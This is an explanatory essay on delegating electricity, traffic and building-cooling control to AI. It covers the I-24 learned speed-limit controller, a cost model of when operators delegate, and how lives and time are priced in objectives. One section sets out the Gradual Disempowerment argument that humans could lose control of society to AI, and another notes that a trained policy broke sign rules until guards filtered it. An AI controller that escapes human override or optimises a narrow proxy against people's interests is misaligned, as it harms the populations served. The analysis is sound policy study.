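# Delegating infrastructure management to AI, and the risks of optimising a population without its consent

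## What infrastructure controllers decide and how much is left to AI

Electricity grids, road networks and water systems need continual adjustment to work. Power stations have to raise and lower their output as people switch appliances on and off, traffic lights have to divide green time between streets, and pumps and valves have to hold the pressure in the pipes. A controller is the person, program or AI system that repeatedly measures the network and makes these adjustments. Most controllers optimise a measure for the whole population they serve, such as the total cost of electricity or the total delay on a road. Operators have long left much of this control to conventional software, but the prospect of passing it to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data is newer. The people who use these networks seldom had any say in which measure is optimised.

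### One control cycle

The dispatch of power stations shows how a controller works. Every few minutes, a grid operator must decide how much power each generator should produce. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas, and PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, both do this with security-constrained economic dispatch, which is conventional optimisation software rather than AI.

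The cycle begins with meters measuring the output of generators, the load and some of the power flows. A program called the state estimator works out the rest, so that the operator has one consistent picture of the network. PJM (2022) sets out this step in its tariff, the rulebook for its market. Next, the operator forecasts demand for the coming interval and checks what would happen if a line or a power station failed. In ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), this security analysis precedes every dispatch run and produces limits on how much power each line may carry. The dispatch program then chooses an output, called a base point, for every generating unit. Each unit moves towards its base point, and the meters take new readings.

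In Texas this loop runs automatically every five minutes and is expected to produce a solution within about 20 seconds, according to ERCOT's control-room manual (2026). The program also starts whenever the grid's frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second, falls below 59.91 or rises above 60.09. Control-room staff watch the logs for errors and follow a written procedure when a run fails.

An adaptive traffic signal goes through the same steps. According to the Federal Highway Administration's 2017 page *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, sensors collect traffic data, software evaluates the data and works out better timings, the signals adopt them, and the process repeats every few minutes. The systems on that page include SCOOT and SCATS, which are also conventional.

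### Objectives, constraints and proxies

In the choosing step, the dispatch program solves an optimisation problem. The objective is the number the controller must minimise or maximise, and the decision variables are the quantities it may set. A constraint is a limit that no choice may break, even to improve the objective. Chen's PJM paper, *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three generators together supply 430 megawatts (MW), and demand is forecast to be 480 MW in ten minutes.

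| Generator | Range (MW) | Largest rise in 10 minutes (MW) | Offer (dollars per MWh) | Output now (MW) | Next output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 100–400 | 10 | 25 | 400 | 400 |
| G2 | 10–150 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| G3 | 10–100 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 20 |

The decision variables are the three outputs, P₁, P₂ and P₃. The objective is to minimise the total cost, 25P₁ + 30P₂ + 35P₃ dollars an hour. The outputs must add up to 480 MW, each generator must stay within its range, and none can raise its output faster than its machinery allows. G1 is the cheapest but already runs at its maximum. On cost alone, G2 would supply the whole 50 MW increase, but it can add only 40 MW in the time available, so the more expensive G3 supplies the other 10. The total cost is 12,500 dollars an hour, 50 more than if G2 could increase its output faster, and G3's offer of 35 dollars sets the price across the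 whole system. If demand is still 480 MW in the next cycle, G2 adds another 10 MW, G3 drops back to its minimum and the price returns to 30 dollars.

This objective does not account for who uses the power or what they use it for. Anything else the operator cares about, such as keeping spare capacity or not overloading a line, affects the answer only if it is added as a constraint or as another term in the objective.

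Total cost is a population-level variable, meaning a total, average or rate over many people that doesn't show how much each person bears. Traffic engineers use similar quantities. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* lists the aims of signal control as throughput, average travel time, delay and fuel consumption. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) puts the delay on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville at 2,107 vehicle-hours over eight congested days, and estimates from a traffic model that optimal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of them. The total would be 2,107 whether about 126,000 vehicles lost a minute each or 2,107 vehicles lost an hour each, and a controller whose only objective is to reduce vehicle-hours would rate the two outcomes equally.

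Generation cost is easy to write down as an objective, but some other goals are not. Crashes, for instance, are too rare to guide a controller that acts twice a minute, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want. The choice of proxy matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. Engineers write the reward, and training produces the rule that turns measurements into actions. For speed limits, this training usually takes place in simulation, as *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

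One such system now runs on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of I-24. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers, most of them at Vanderbilt University, built it. A separate copy of the same trained policy controls each gantry. It uses the traffic speed and density at nearby sensors, along with the limit that the next gantry down the road is about to post, to choose a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward used to train the policy has three parts. The first penalises high limits in congested traffic, the second favours limits that step down smoothly ahead of a queue, and the third favours high limits when the road is clear. The second part is a proxy for safety, because it scores the pattern of posted limits in the hope that slowing traffic gradually will reduce collisions.

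The researchers trained eight of these agents on seven simulated miles, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, and then tested the policy on a simulation of the full corridor. American road-sign standards allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 miles per hour from one gantry to the next. The reward encouraged gradual drops, but the trained policy could still break this rule, so the researchers added a filter that removes any forbidden limit before the policy chooses.

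### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system authority over a decision. It comes in degrees:

1. The AI advises. It forecasts, ranks or warns, and people decide what to do about it.
2. The AI proposes and a human approves. It works out a specific action, which takes effect only when someone accepts it.
3. The AI acts and a human can override. The action takes effect by itself, and an operator can cancel it.
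4. The AI acts with no human in the loop. Nobody is in a position to cancel the action before it has done its work.

An override is the power to cancel a controller's setting. The operator or a person affected by the setting may hold it, but on a road or a grid usually only the operator does.

The scale measures the software's authority, not its sophistication. When a grid's frequency drifts, generators automatically steady it in about 30 seconds, which Caltech (2025) lecture slides class as decentralised control. No human could step in at that speed, and no AI is involved. ERCOT's dispatch program also acts automatically while people monitor it. Full automation is therefore not new in infrastructure. Learned controllers differ in that nobody wrote the rule they follow, so an engineer cannot simply read it to predict what the system will do next.

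Government guidance mainly distinguishes AI systems that advise operators from those that act. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for the owners of systems that run physical processes. The document focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies recommend that operators put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes. They urge caution with active systems, which directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it, and they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also want every AI-run process to be able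 to fall back on traditional automation or manual control.

The line between advice and control is not always clear, because advice can feed straight into a machine. In Chen's example, a forecast of 440 MW leaves the price at 30 dollars, while a forecast of 480 MW raises it to 35 dollars for everyone and draws extra output from the most expensive generator. If a learned model made that forecast and nobody checked it before the dispatch program ran, the model would in effect have changed the generators' output, although its formal role was only to predict. To place a system on the scale, one has to know how its output is used, and operators' published documents do not always make that clear.

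### Where AI acts and where it only advises

In closed-loop control, a system's output changes the network, and the next measurement of the network feeds back into the system. At least one public road, I-24, has a learned controller in everyday use that works this way. On power grids, AI mostly forecasts and helps with planning and maintenance, while AI control is limited to trials, research funding and sales material.

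ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for large customers with flexible demand. They forecast from two hours to a week ahead, and staff use them to spot problems in the market. ERCOT was still developing another tool to find faulty data going into the dispatch program, because some errors had gone undetected for more than six months. Using machine learning to speed up the real-time optimisation is listed only as a potential use. Having a language model recommend emergency measures, such as load shedding (deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running), is also still only an idea. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do, and adds that few of its staff are prepared to build them. PJM was at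 a similar stage in 2024, when *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* described the company's work as experimentation.

Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, describes a similar situation at the utilities that deliver power to customers. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and early detection of equipment faults. National Grid is working with the company GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, uses a Google weather model to forecast demand; its finance chief said that an error of one degree can shift demand by about 100 MW. ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December, also concerns planning, for new grid connections. These tools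 help with forecasting, maintenance and planning but do not open or close switches.

Utilities may be leaving more to AI than this suggests. Santee Cooper also intends to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones. New York's utility regulator, which ordered companies in September 2026 to list their uses of AI, said the extent of use was unclear. However, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, and one expert it cites doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

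The nearest thing to AI control on the power system operates on the customer's side of the meter. Emerald AI sells software that responds to a utility's request for lower demand by slowing, pausing or moving computing jobs inside a data centre. In a British test, it cut the load of an AI computing site by more than a third in under a minute. The company says that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that each data centre sets in advance a minimum for its load. The software therefore acts within agreed limits, for a customer that signed up. The results so far come from demonstrations. Emerald AI and its partners planned to open a 96 MW site in Virginia in late 2026 to prove the method at scale.

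Claims about grids that run themselves go further than this. Larson (2026) reported in July, in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding does not show that the tools are in use. Sean Burri, a Dominion Energy engineer who gave his personal views in Utility Dive, considers grids that isolate faults and reroute power by themselves "no longer speculative". However, he names no utility that has given AI such control, and he argues at length for keeping engineers in charge.

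Traffic control on roads has gone further, though on a small scale. Since 8 March 2024, the I-24 policy has chosen new, legally binding speed limits every 30 seconds. The traffic centre's software checks and posts each limit without an operator's approval, though staff can lower the permitted maximum, for example during roadworks. The system is therefore at the third degree, where it acts and people can intervene.

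Fixed rules intervene far more often than people do. After the policy chooses a speed limit, what Zhang and colleagues call safety guards can change it, for instance when it differs too much from the speed of traffic. Over six months and 34 million decisions, the guards left the policy's choice unchanged 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the corrections came from a few gantries where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. Leaving those out raises the figure to about 98%, which CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports as "98% effectiveness". That figure is the share of decisions that no guard changed, and does not measure any benefit to drivers. It also averages in quiet hours and falls to 86.5% in the eastbound rush hour, so the guards correct the policy most often when the road is busiest.

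Timing also weakens the human override, because the people who could cancel the controller's action often learn of an event from the controller. In the first half of 2024, the policy reacted to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, while the traffic centre's own record of the same events began more than nine minutes after they started. Some staff now treat an odd speed limit as a sign of an incident and point a camera at the location.

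Crashes while the system was showing reduced limits fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. But an older rule-based program ran the system for part of that year, so the fall does not measure what the AI added.

On the streets around the highway, the same project's software recommends changes to traffic signal timing rather than controlling the signals, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). The team is still working to launch the system for those roads, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* goes further and proposes a learned controller that would set the speed limit on every road of a city network and decide which way each lane runs.

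It is harder to tell how much water utilities leave to AI. CISA and its partners name dams and wastewater treatment among the systems that can harm people, and they note that some modern industrial controllers already run small trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies or holding a process in a safe state. But such controllers are sold to many industries, so their existence does not establish that any water utility lets AI move its valves or pumps. The guidance's worked example is an AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance.

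### People who cannot leave the network

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ignore it or try another product, but a household has only one connection to the grid and one water main. ERCOT's decisions affect more than 27 million customers, and a customer who objects to how it dispatches power cannot choose a different operator. People can move house or buy a generator, but few are able to do either just to avoid a policy they disagree with.

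A single setting also applies to everyone at once. The I-24 gantries show the same speed limit over every lane of a highway that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Drivers can disobey, and the designers expected most of them to, but Zhang and colleagues point out that cars that comply hold back the cars behind them. A driver who never agreed to the limit and is willing to risk a fine may therefore still end up driving at it.

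On a grid the dependence is physical. All the large generators turn in step, so when people draw more power than the stations supply, the machines slow down and the frequency drops for everybody. The operator then works out new settings centrally, using measurements from its whole area. If generation still can't catch up, the operator has to cut power to some customers, which is called load shedding. A household can therefore lose power because a station hundreds of miles away failed, or because of what other people switched on.

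## Why costs and benefits favour delegation

Operators have practical reasons to hand more of these decisions to AI. A learned controller can compare more options than a control-room crew in the time available, extra copies cost little, and better control can postpone expensive construction. But the operator usually keeps only part of the savings and pays for only part of any damage, so a decision that suits the operator may not suit the people on the network.

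### Speed, staff, construction and rivalry

The cooling plant of a large building has too many possible combinations of settings for a human operator to compare by hand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. Every five minutes the system reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and water flow, and has about a minute to choose 12 settings. It scores around 100,000 combinations, discards any that its model predicts will break a limit, and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The fixed rules that normally run such plants do not make this comparison.

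Staff time is another constraint. Many American traffic signals follow fixed timing plans, and engineers have to collect data by hand before they can revise them. *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) reports that these revisions happen only every three to five years, while traffic keeps changing. The team built a system that uses data from connected cars already on the road and can produce new plans every few weeks. It uses a statistical traffic model and conventional optimisation rather than a learned controller, but, as with a learned controller, adding another junction takes little extra labour.

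Software that trims peak demand can also delay construction, because engineers size power lines for the few hours of highest demand. In an example with invented figures, a city-owned utility postpones a $100 million project by five years and earns 7% a year on its money. It would have to set aside only about $71 million today, so the delay is worth about $29 million.

Demand is growing fast enough to make such delays valuable. New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, opened a proceeding in February 2026 on how very large customers connect to the grid (*Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments*, 2026). AI causes part of the growth in demand, and Wilden describes utilities turning to AI to manage it.

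Growth also makes utilities compete for customers. A company planning a data centre can choose between regions, so a utility that takes years to connect it may lose its business. Portland General Electric has invested in AI-powered flexibility to speed up data-centre connections, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Vendors encourage utilities to see this as a race. Santamaria (2026), in *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*, argues that utilities "moving first" on AI-powered grid planning get faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs. Santamaria heads the energy and utilities business at Amazon Web Services, which sells computing services to utilities, so this is a sales argument as well as a report. A manager who believes it will still feel pressure to adopt AI before neighbouring utilities do.

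### What field trials have measured

Luo and colleagues ran the cooling trials at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing rule-based controller controlled the cooling on alternate days for about three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept conditions within the agreed limits about as often as the old controller did.

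The trials may understate the saving over an ordinary plant, because the old controller had just had a tune-up. But they may also overstate the saving, because they took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved least in warm weather and under heavy load, when the machines had little slack. The companies that built the system also measured its performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the results but describes them as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

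Larger claims have weaker support. In 2016, Google reported that recommendations from a neural network had cut its cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that later researchers criticised this figure because it had no peer review and nobody could reproduce it. The paper also cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre.

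Wang and colleagues tested their traffic-signal system in Birmingham, Michigan, in 2022. It checked all 34 of the city's signalled junctions and found room for improvement at two isolated ones and along two of the three main corridors. The team compared weekday traffic in the three weeks before and after the change. On Adams Road, the average delay at each junction fell by 12%, from 13.9 seconds to 12.2, and the number of stops fell by 19%. On Old Woodward Avenue, delay fell by only 4%, and around midday it rose slightly. The paper's headline figures, up to 20% less delay and 30% fewer stops, are the best cases. General Motors, which supplied the data, and the county road commission both had staff on the team. The team compared each corridor only with its own past, so other changes in traffic between March and April could have affected the result.

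AI now directly controls signals at 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district. It can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adds up to 15 seconds of green when a queue builds. *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports that average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the junctions. The newspaper names no outside evaluator and gives no comparison period, so these figures deserve less weight than Birmingham's smaller ones. *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive signals cut trip times by 11% at peak hours and 8% at other times in China's 100 most congested cities.

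The size of a reported saving depends heavily on what the new system is compared with. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) simulated a conventional controller that lengthens or shortens green lights as vehicles arrive. With its default settings, the controller performed 57% worse than a fixed timing plan. Lowering one setting, the longest permitted green, made it perform 71% better than that plan. A vendor could therefore make a new controller look impressive by testing it against a badly tuned old one.

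Where the existing system is already good, the gain can be small. The economics survey describes a two-week trial at DiDi, a ride-hailing company, in which a learned system helped match drivers with passengers in five cities. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% on average, with results ranging from a 0.7% fall in the worst city to a 2% rise in the best.

Most of the research has not been tested on a real network or plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five tested them on physical hardware or in a working facility.

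Ullah and colleagues also point out that savings can shrink once people respond to them. They write the net saving as

net saving = [E(old controller, old demand) − E(new controller, old demand)] − [E(new controller, new demand) − E(new controller, old demand)],

where E is the energy used. The first bracket is the saving that studies normally report. The second is the extra energy used because cheaper computing leads customers to buy more of it. Suppose a data centre uses 100 units of energy, a new controller cuts this to 90, and customers then buy 5% more computing. If energy rises in step with computing, the centre uses 94.5 units and the net saving is 5.5 rather than 10. None of the 28 studies included the second bracket. Faster roads can attract extra traffic in the same way.

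### The delegation rule

Five quantities capture the operator's choice:

- B is the yearly saving from delegation.
- s is the operator's share of that saving.
- p is the yearly chance of a serious failure, over and above the chance under the present arrangement. Human operators make mistakes too, so only the extra risk counts.
- H is the total harm if the failure happens.
- k is the share of the harm that the operator pays for.

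The operator expects to gain if sB > kpH. Society as a whole gains only if B > pH. The following example uses invented figures: B = $20 million, s = 0.5, p = 1%, H = $3 billion and k = 0.1.

| | Share of saving (million dollars a year) | Share of expected harm (million dollars a year) | Net (million dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 27 | −17 |
| Society | 20 | 30 | −10 |

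Delegation leaves the operator $7 million a year better off but society $10 million a year worse off. Even a careful, honest operator that knows all five numbers may delegate, because it receives half the benefit and bears a tenth of the risk.

The operator in this example would accept a yearly failure risk of up to 3.3%, the point at which its share of the expected harm reaches $10 million. Society's limit is 0.67%. The operator's limit is s/k times society's, or five times in this example. The two limits are equal only when the operator pays the same share of the harm as it keeps of the saving (k = s).

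A low k is realistic for large disasters, because no company can pay out more than it owns. An operator worth $300 million can cover at most a tenth of a $3 billion loss, whatever a court orders.

If k is larger than s, the rule works the other way. For example, a city's new signals might save $20 million a year, nearly all of it in drivers' time, but carry a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion failure. If the city's own budget gets 5% of the saving and the city would pay half the damages, it expects to lose $4 million a year and turns the system down, even though society would expect to gain $10 million a year.

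The rule also has limits. It treats a 1% chance of losing $3 billion as equal to a certain loss of $30 million, although many people would pay more than that to avoid the risk of a catastrophe. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so projects can pass the test even if the same neighbourhood bears the losses every time.

### Harms that nobody puts in the accounts

An electricity meter records the saving from a cooling controller in kilowatt-hours, which already have a price. A water utility can count the leaks its software finds and measure the water saved. But harms such as unfair treatment or the loss of a choice have no agreed unit and no line in the operator's budget, and the operator may hear of them only if someone complains. A tenant who finds a room too warm may put up with it, while the energy saving appears in the next report.

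Even the people who run a plant struggle to write down everything they care about. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily recognise a problem on seeing it, but could hardly list every possible problem in advance. The team ended up with 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. Some of the 24 proved too strict, and both the AI and the old controller broke them until the engineers revised them. These limits covered physical quantities such as temperature and flow. The building managers set the limits on comfort, on behalf of everyone who lived, worked or received treatment there.

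Some physical costs go uncounted as well. None of the 28 data-centre studies that Ullah and colleagues classified included the water a facility uses, although a water meter could measure it. Researchers who leave out water are unlikely to have included effects on dignity, which are harder to measure.

The Beijing signals show how a benefit to the operator can involve an uncounted loss for others. The system's cameras can follow one vehicle from junction to junction, and the authorities also use them to catch illegal U-turns. The Beijing Daily article presents cheaper enforcement as another advantage but does not put a value on the privacy of the drivers the cameras follow.

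This matters for the delegation rule because H contains only the harms that someone has priced. A regulator could make the operator pay for all of H and still get the wrong decision if H leaves out the harms people mind most.

### Lost skill and the difficulty of going back

An operator that delegates a task gradually loses the ability to do it. Staff who no longer set the controls get less practice, and managers have little reason to replace them when they retire. Written procedures fall out of date as the equipment changes. The manual override still exists, but fewer people know when to use it or what to do afterwards.

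Some of the loss of human skills can happen before the AI arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a company expects to automate a job, it has less reason to train people for it, and young workers have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people then becomes an argument for automation.

The invented example shows how this can lock an operator in. Suppose that after some years the chance of failure turns out to be 5% rather than 1%. Delegation now has an expected net cost of $5 million a year to the operator and $130 million a year to society. If hiring and training a new crew would cost $30 million, the operator would need six years to recover the money. It may well keep the AI, even though it would never have adopted it knowing the chance of failure was 5%.

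Operators can reduce the problem by keeping another controller ready. The cooling system returned control to the old rule-based controller whenever it found no safe action, and the two also alternated daily. A permanent installation does not alternate controllers, and an operator that wants to save money will be tempted to stop maintaining the old one. The fallback that CISA and its partners recommend may fail if nobody practises using it.

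New York's regulators have begun to treat dependence on AI as a risk in its own right. When they ordered utilities to list their uses of AI, they also warned of a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this reasoning from single operators to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, and give two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot entirely neglect the people who supply them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

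If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A firm that insists on close human oversight will decide more slowly and pay more than a firm that does not, and it may lose its customers. AI is also easier to scale than a human workforce, because training an expert takes years while copying a program takes only computing power. Managers who would rather keep humans in charge may therefore hand control to AI to keep their firms in business. The loss of human influence then spreads beyond these firms, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence regulation and public opinion.

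In this account, people as a whole can lose their say even if each system does what its owner asks and no AI seeks power or deceives anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become permanent and could even end in human extinction.

Infrastructure is a small-scale example of the dependence they describe. A control-room crew ordered to cut power to a district for a bad reason can question the order, delay it or tell a journalist. Replacing the crew with software removes that check, even if the software follows the same written rules.

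Kulveit and colleagues answer two common objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all thinking tasks. The second is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. The researchers reply that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so the institutions that might intervene would be weakening at the same time.

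Critics also argue that if AI systems did what their users wanted, they could warn people about the danger and help them organise against it. The paper argues that aligning individual systems is not enough, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will help it compete, and competition drives the process. This answer is weaker if governments and ordinary citizens have equally capable AI, so the dispute depends partly on who would have access to it.

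The argument also fits power and water networks badly because most are local monopolies, so a utility that keeps its human operators does not lose households to a faster rival. It may lose a data centre to another region, but that pressure is much weaker than what a company faces when all its customers can leave. Kulveit and colleagues also wrote that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" compared with human labour, which is hard to apply to utilities that already answer to a regulator. They explain how people could lose control gradually, but they do not measure how fast this is happening on any network.

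### Why operators hold back

Liability changes k directly. In the invented example, the operator loses its $7 million gain once it has to pay for a third of the harm. Regulation can have a similar effect by penalising failures, or it can forbid some kinds of delegation.

AI outputs that nobody can audit add to the operator's risk. A utility generally has to persuade its regulator that it acted prudently before it can charge customers for a mistake. Without a record of how the AI reached its decision, the utility may be unable to show this, and its shareholders could have to pay. This may be one reason for the limited use that Wilden reported.

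The way many utilities earn money also discourages them from delegating. Investor-owned utilities in the United States generally earn a regulated profit on the capital they invest, but pass operating costs on to customers without profit. A utility that cuts its operating costs may keep the saving only until the regulator next resets its prices. Deferring construction can reduce its profit. If software makes a $100 million line unnecessary and the permitted return is 9%, shareholders forgo about $9 million in profit in the line's first year. In the delegation rule, s is then close to zero or negative. Economists call the resulting preference for building the Averch–Johnson effect.

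Operators that adopt learned controllers often limit what they hand over. According to the economics survey, companies confine reinforcement learning to one component of a larger system. The cooling AI, for instance, chose targets for the plant's existing controllers and did not drive the machinery itself. This arrangement gives up some of the possible saving to reduce p.

### What refusing automation costs

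Caution about automation can also hurt people. Two American cities recently set some traffic signals to stay red until a vehicle approaches and to turn green early for drivers who keep to the speed limit. McMurray (2026), in *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights*, reports that Albuquerque credits the signals with a dramatic drop in crashes and injuries on one busy route. At the first junction Portland tested, the average speed fell from 39 mph to the 30 mph limit. The signals use speed sensors and automatic rules, and the article does not describe them as AI. The figures come from the cities themselves. If the figures are right, a city that rejects the signals for a similar road because it distrusts automation is accepting crashes it could prevent.

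Refusing to delegate can also have a large financial cost. Ding and colleagues estimate that adaptive signals across the 100 Chinese cities would cost $1.48 billion a year and bring benefits worth $31.82 billion in saved time and fuel and lower carbon emissions. Most of those benefits go to drivers and the wider public rather than to the city departments that would buy the equipment. The delegation rule predicts too little automation in this situation.

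Driverless cars raise the same question about what to compare a machine with. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a company analysis reported by Fortune in November 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, agrees that being safer than humans is better than nothing, but objects that human drivers set an "unlivable standard". Keeping human drivers because the machine is imperfect would leave more people injured, though a street with lower speeds and fewer cars might be safer still.

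## How a population is reduced to one objective

A controller can rank two settings only once somebody has turned their effects on everyone into a single number. To build that number, someone has to choose which effects to measure, convert them to a common unit, decide how much weight to give each person's share, and add the results. Economists did this long before anyone considered AI controllers, mostly to choose between road and bridge projects, and many of the official figures below come from that work. An engineer who writes a reward for a learned controller takes the same steps, even if nobody records them.

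### Turning time, lives and blackouts into money

An invented railway crossing in USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides from the US Department of Transportation, shows how the conversion works. Trains hold up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each, and seven people have died at the crossing in ten years. Separating the road from the railway would end both problems. The department assumes 1.52 people in each car and values an hour of each person's time at $21.80, so a year of delay costs

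(2/60) × 1,000 × 1.52 × $21.80 × 365 = $403,155.

It values each death prevented at $13.7 million, so preventing 0.7 deaths a year is worth $9.59 million. Adding the other benefit brings the project's yearly total to just under $10 million.

Once both effects are in dollars, one death always counts the same as about 628,000 hours of travel. Suppose a controller could save a minute for each of the 160,000 vehicles that use I-24 every day, again with 1.52 people in each. The time saved would equal the value of one life every five months or so. A controller with only these two terms in its objective would therefore save that minute even if it caused one extra death every six months.

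To get the $21.80, the department divides the median household's yearly income by 2,080 working hours and takes a percentage that depends on the kind of trip (White, 2016, *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*). The *Cal-B/C Federal Comparison of Value Matrix* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, lists $21.80 an hour for local personal trips and $28.20 for trips between cities, in 2024 dollars, with waiting time counted double. California's own figure is $16.45 in 2021 dollars, about half the state's average hourly wage.

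The department's method, like a total of vehicle-hours, counts every minute saved equally, however many people share the saving. White acknowledges research suggesting that very small savings may be worth almost nothing, but finds no convincing evidence of where a cut-off would lie. He also concedes that going from individual choices to a whole society "implies subjective assumptions about the influence of incomes".

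The campaign group Transportation for America objects to that influence in *Value of time* (2022), arguing that a minimum-wage worker's time counts for less than a wealthy person's. This is wrong for two drivers on the same local road, because the standard federal figure is $21.80 for both. The objection is stronger when a planner compares different forms of transport, because White allows a higher value for a form whose passengers have higher incomes.

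The value of a statistical life is the value placed on preventing one death. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives it as $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, a figure in effect since March 2026. The figure combines what many people would each pay for a small reduction in risk, rather than pricing any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

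Britain uses a similar figure. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, argues that leaving the figure out would in effect value human safety at zero. But the guide also warns that the figure is a population average and is not meant for emergencies or rescues. A controller that used it to choose which district to black out during an ice storm would be using it in a situation the guide rules out.

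For blackouts themselves, grid operators use the value of lost load, in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity not supplied. In April 2025 the federal energy regulator allowed MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, to raise its figure from $3,500 to $10,000, as Cook (2025) reported in *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*. That is $10 for each kilowatt-hour a household goes without. In a dispatch problem like Chen's, an engineer can add it to the objective:

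minimise (cost of generation) + $10,000 × (MWh not supplied).

The program will then buy power from any available generator that charges less than $10,000 per MWh before it leaves customers without electricity.

In slides proposing to nearly triple the figure, MISO (2024) explained that high prices during shortages encourage companies to prepare for them, for example by buying fuel in advance. The increase did not mean that blackouts had become three times worse for households. MISO also agreed to design a way to turn off the $10,000 value during long load-shedding events, according to RTO Insider's *MISO to Limit Use of $10K VOLL During Long-duration Outages*. Turning it off may make sense for a market price, but it would be odd for a measure of harm, because a household usually suffers more as a blackout goes on. An engineer who copied the number into a controller's objective would be using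 a price meant to influence power companies as if it measured what customers lose.

### Three ways to add people together

After the conversion, each person or district has a number, u, that measures how well they do under a given policy. The designer still has to combine these numbers.

The most common method is the weighted sum, which multiplies each person's u by a weight and picks the policy with the highest total. With equal weights, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, and a large enough gain for some people outweighs any loss to others.

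Max-min selects the policy that makes the lowest u in the population as high as possible. Gains to anyone better off count only to break ties.

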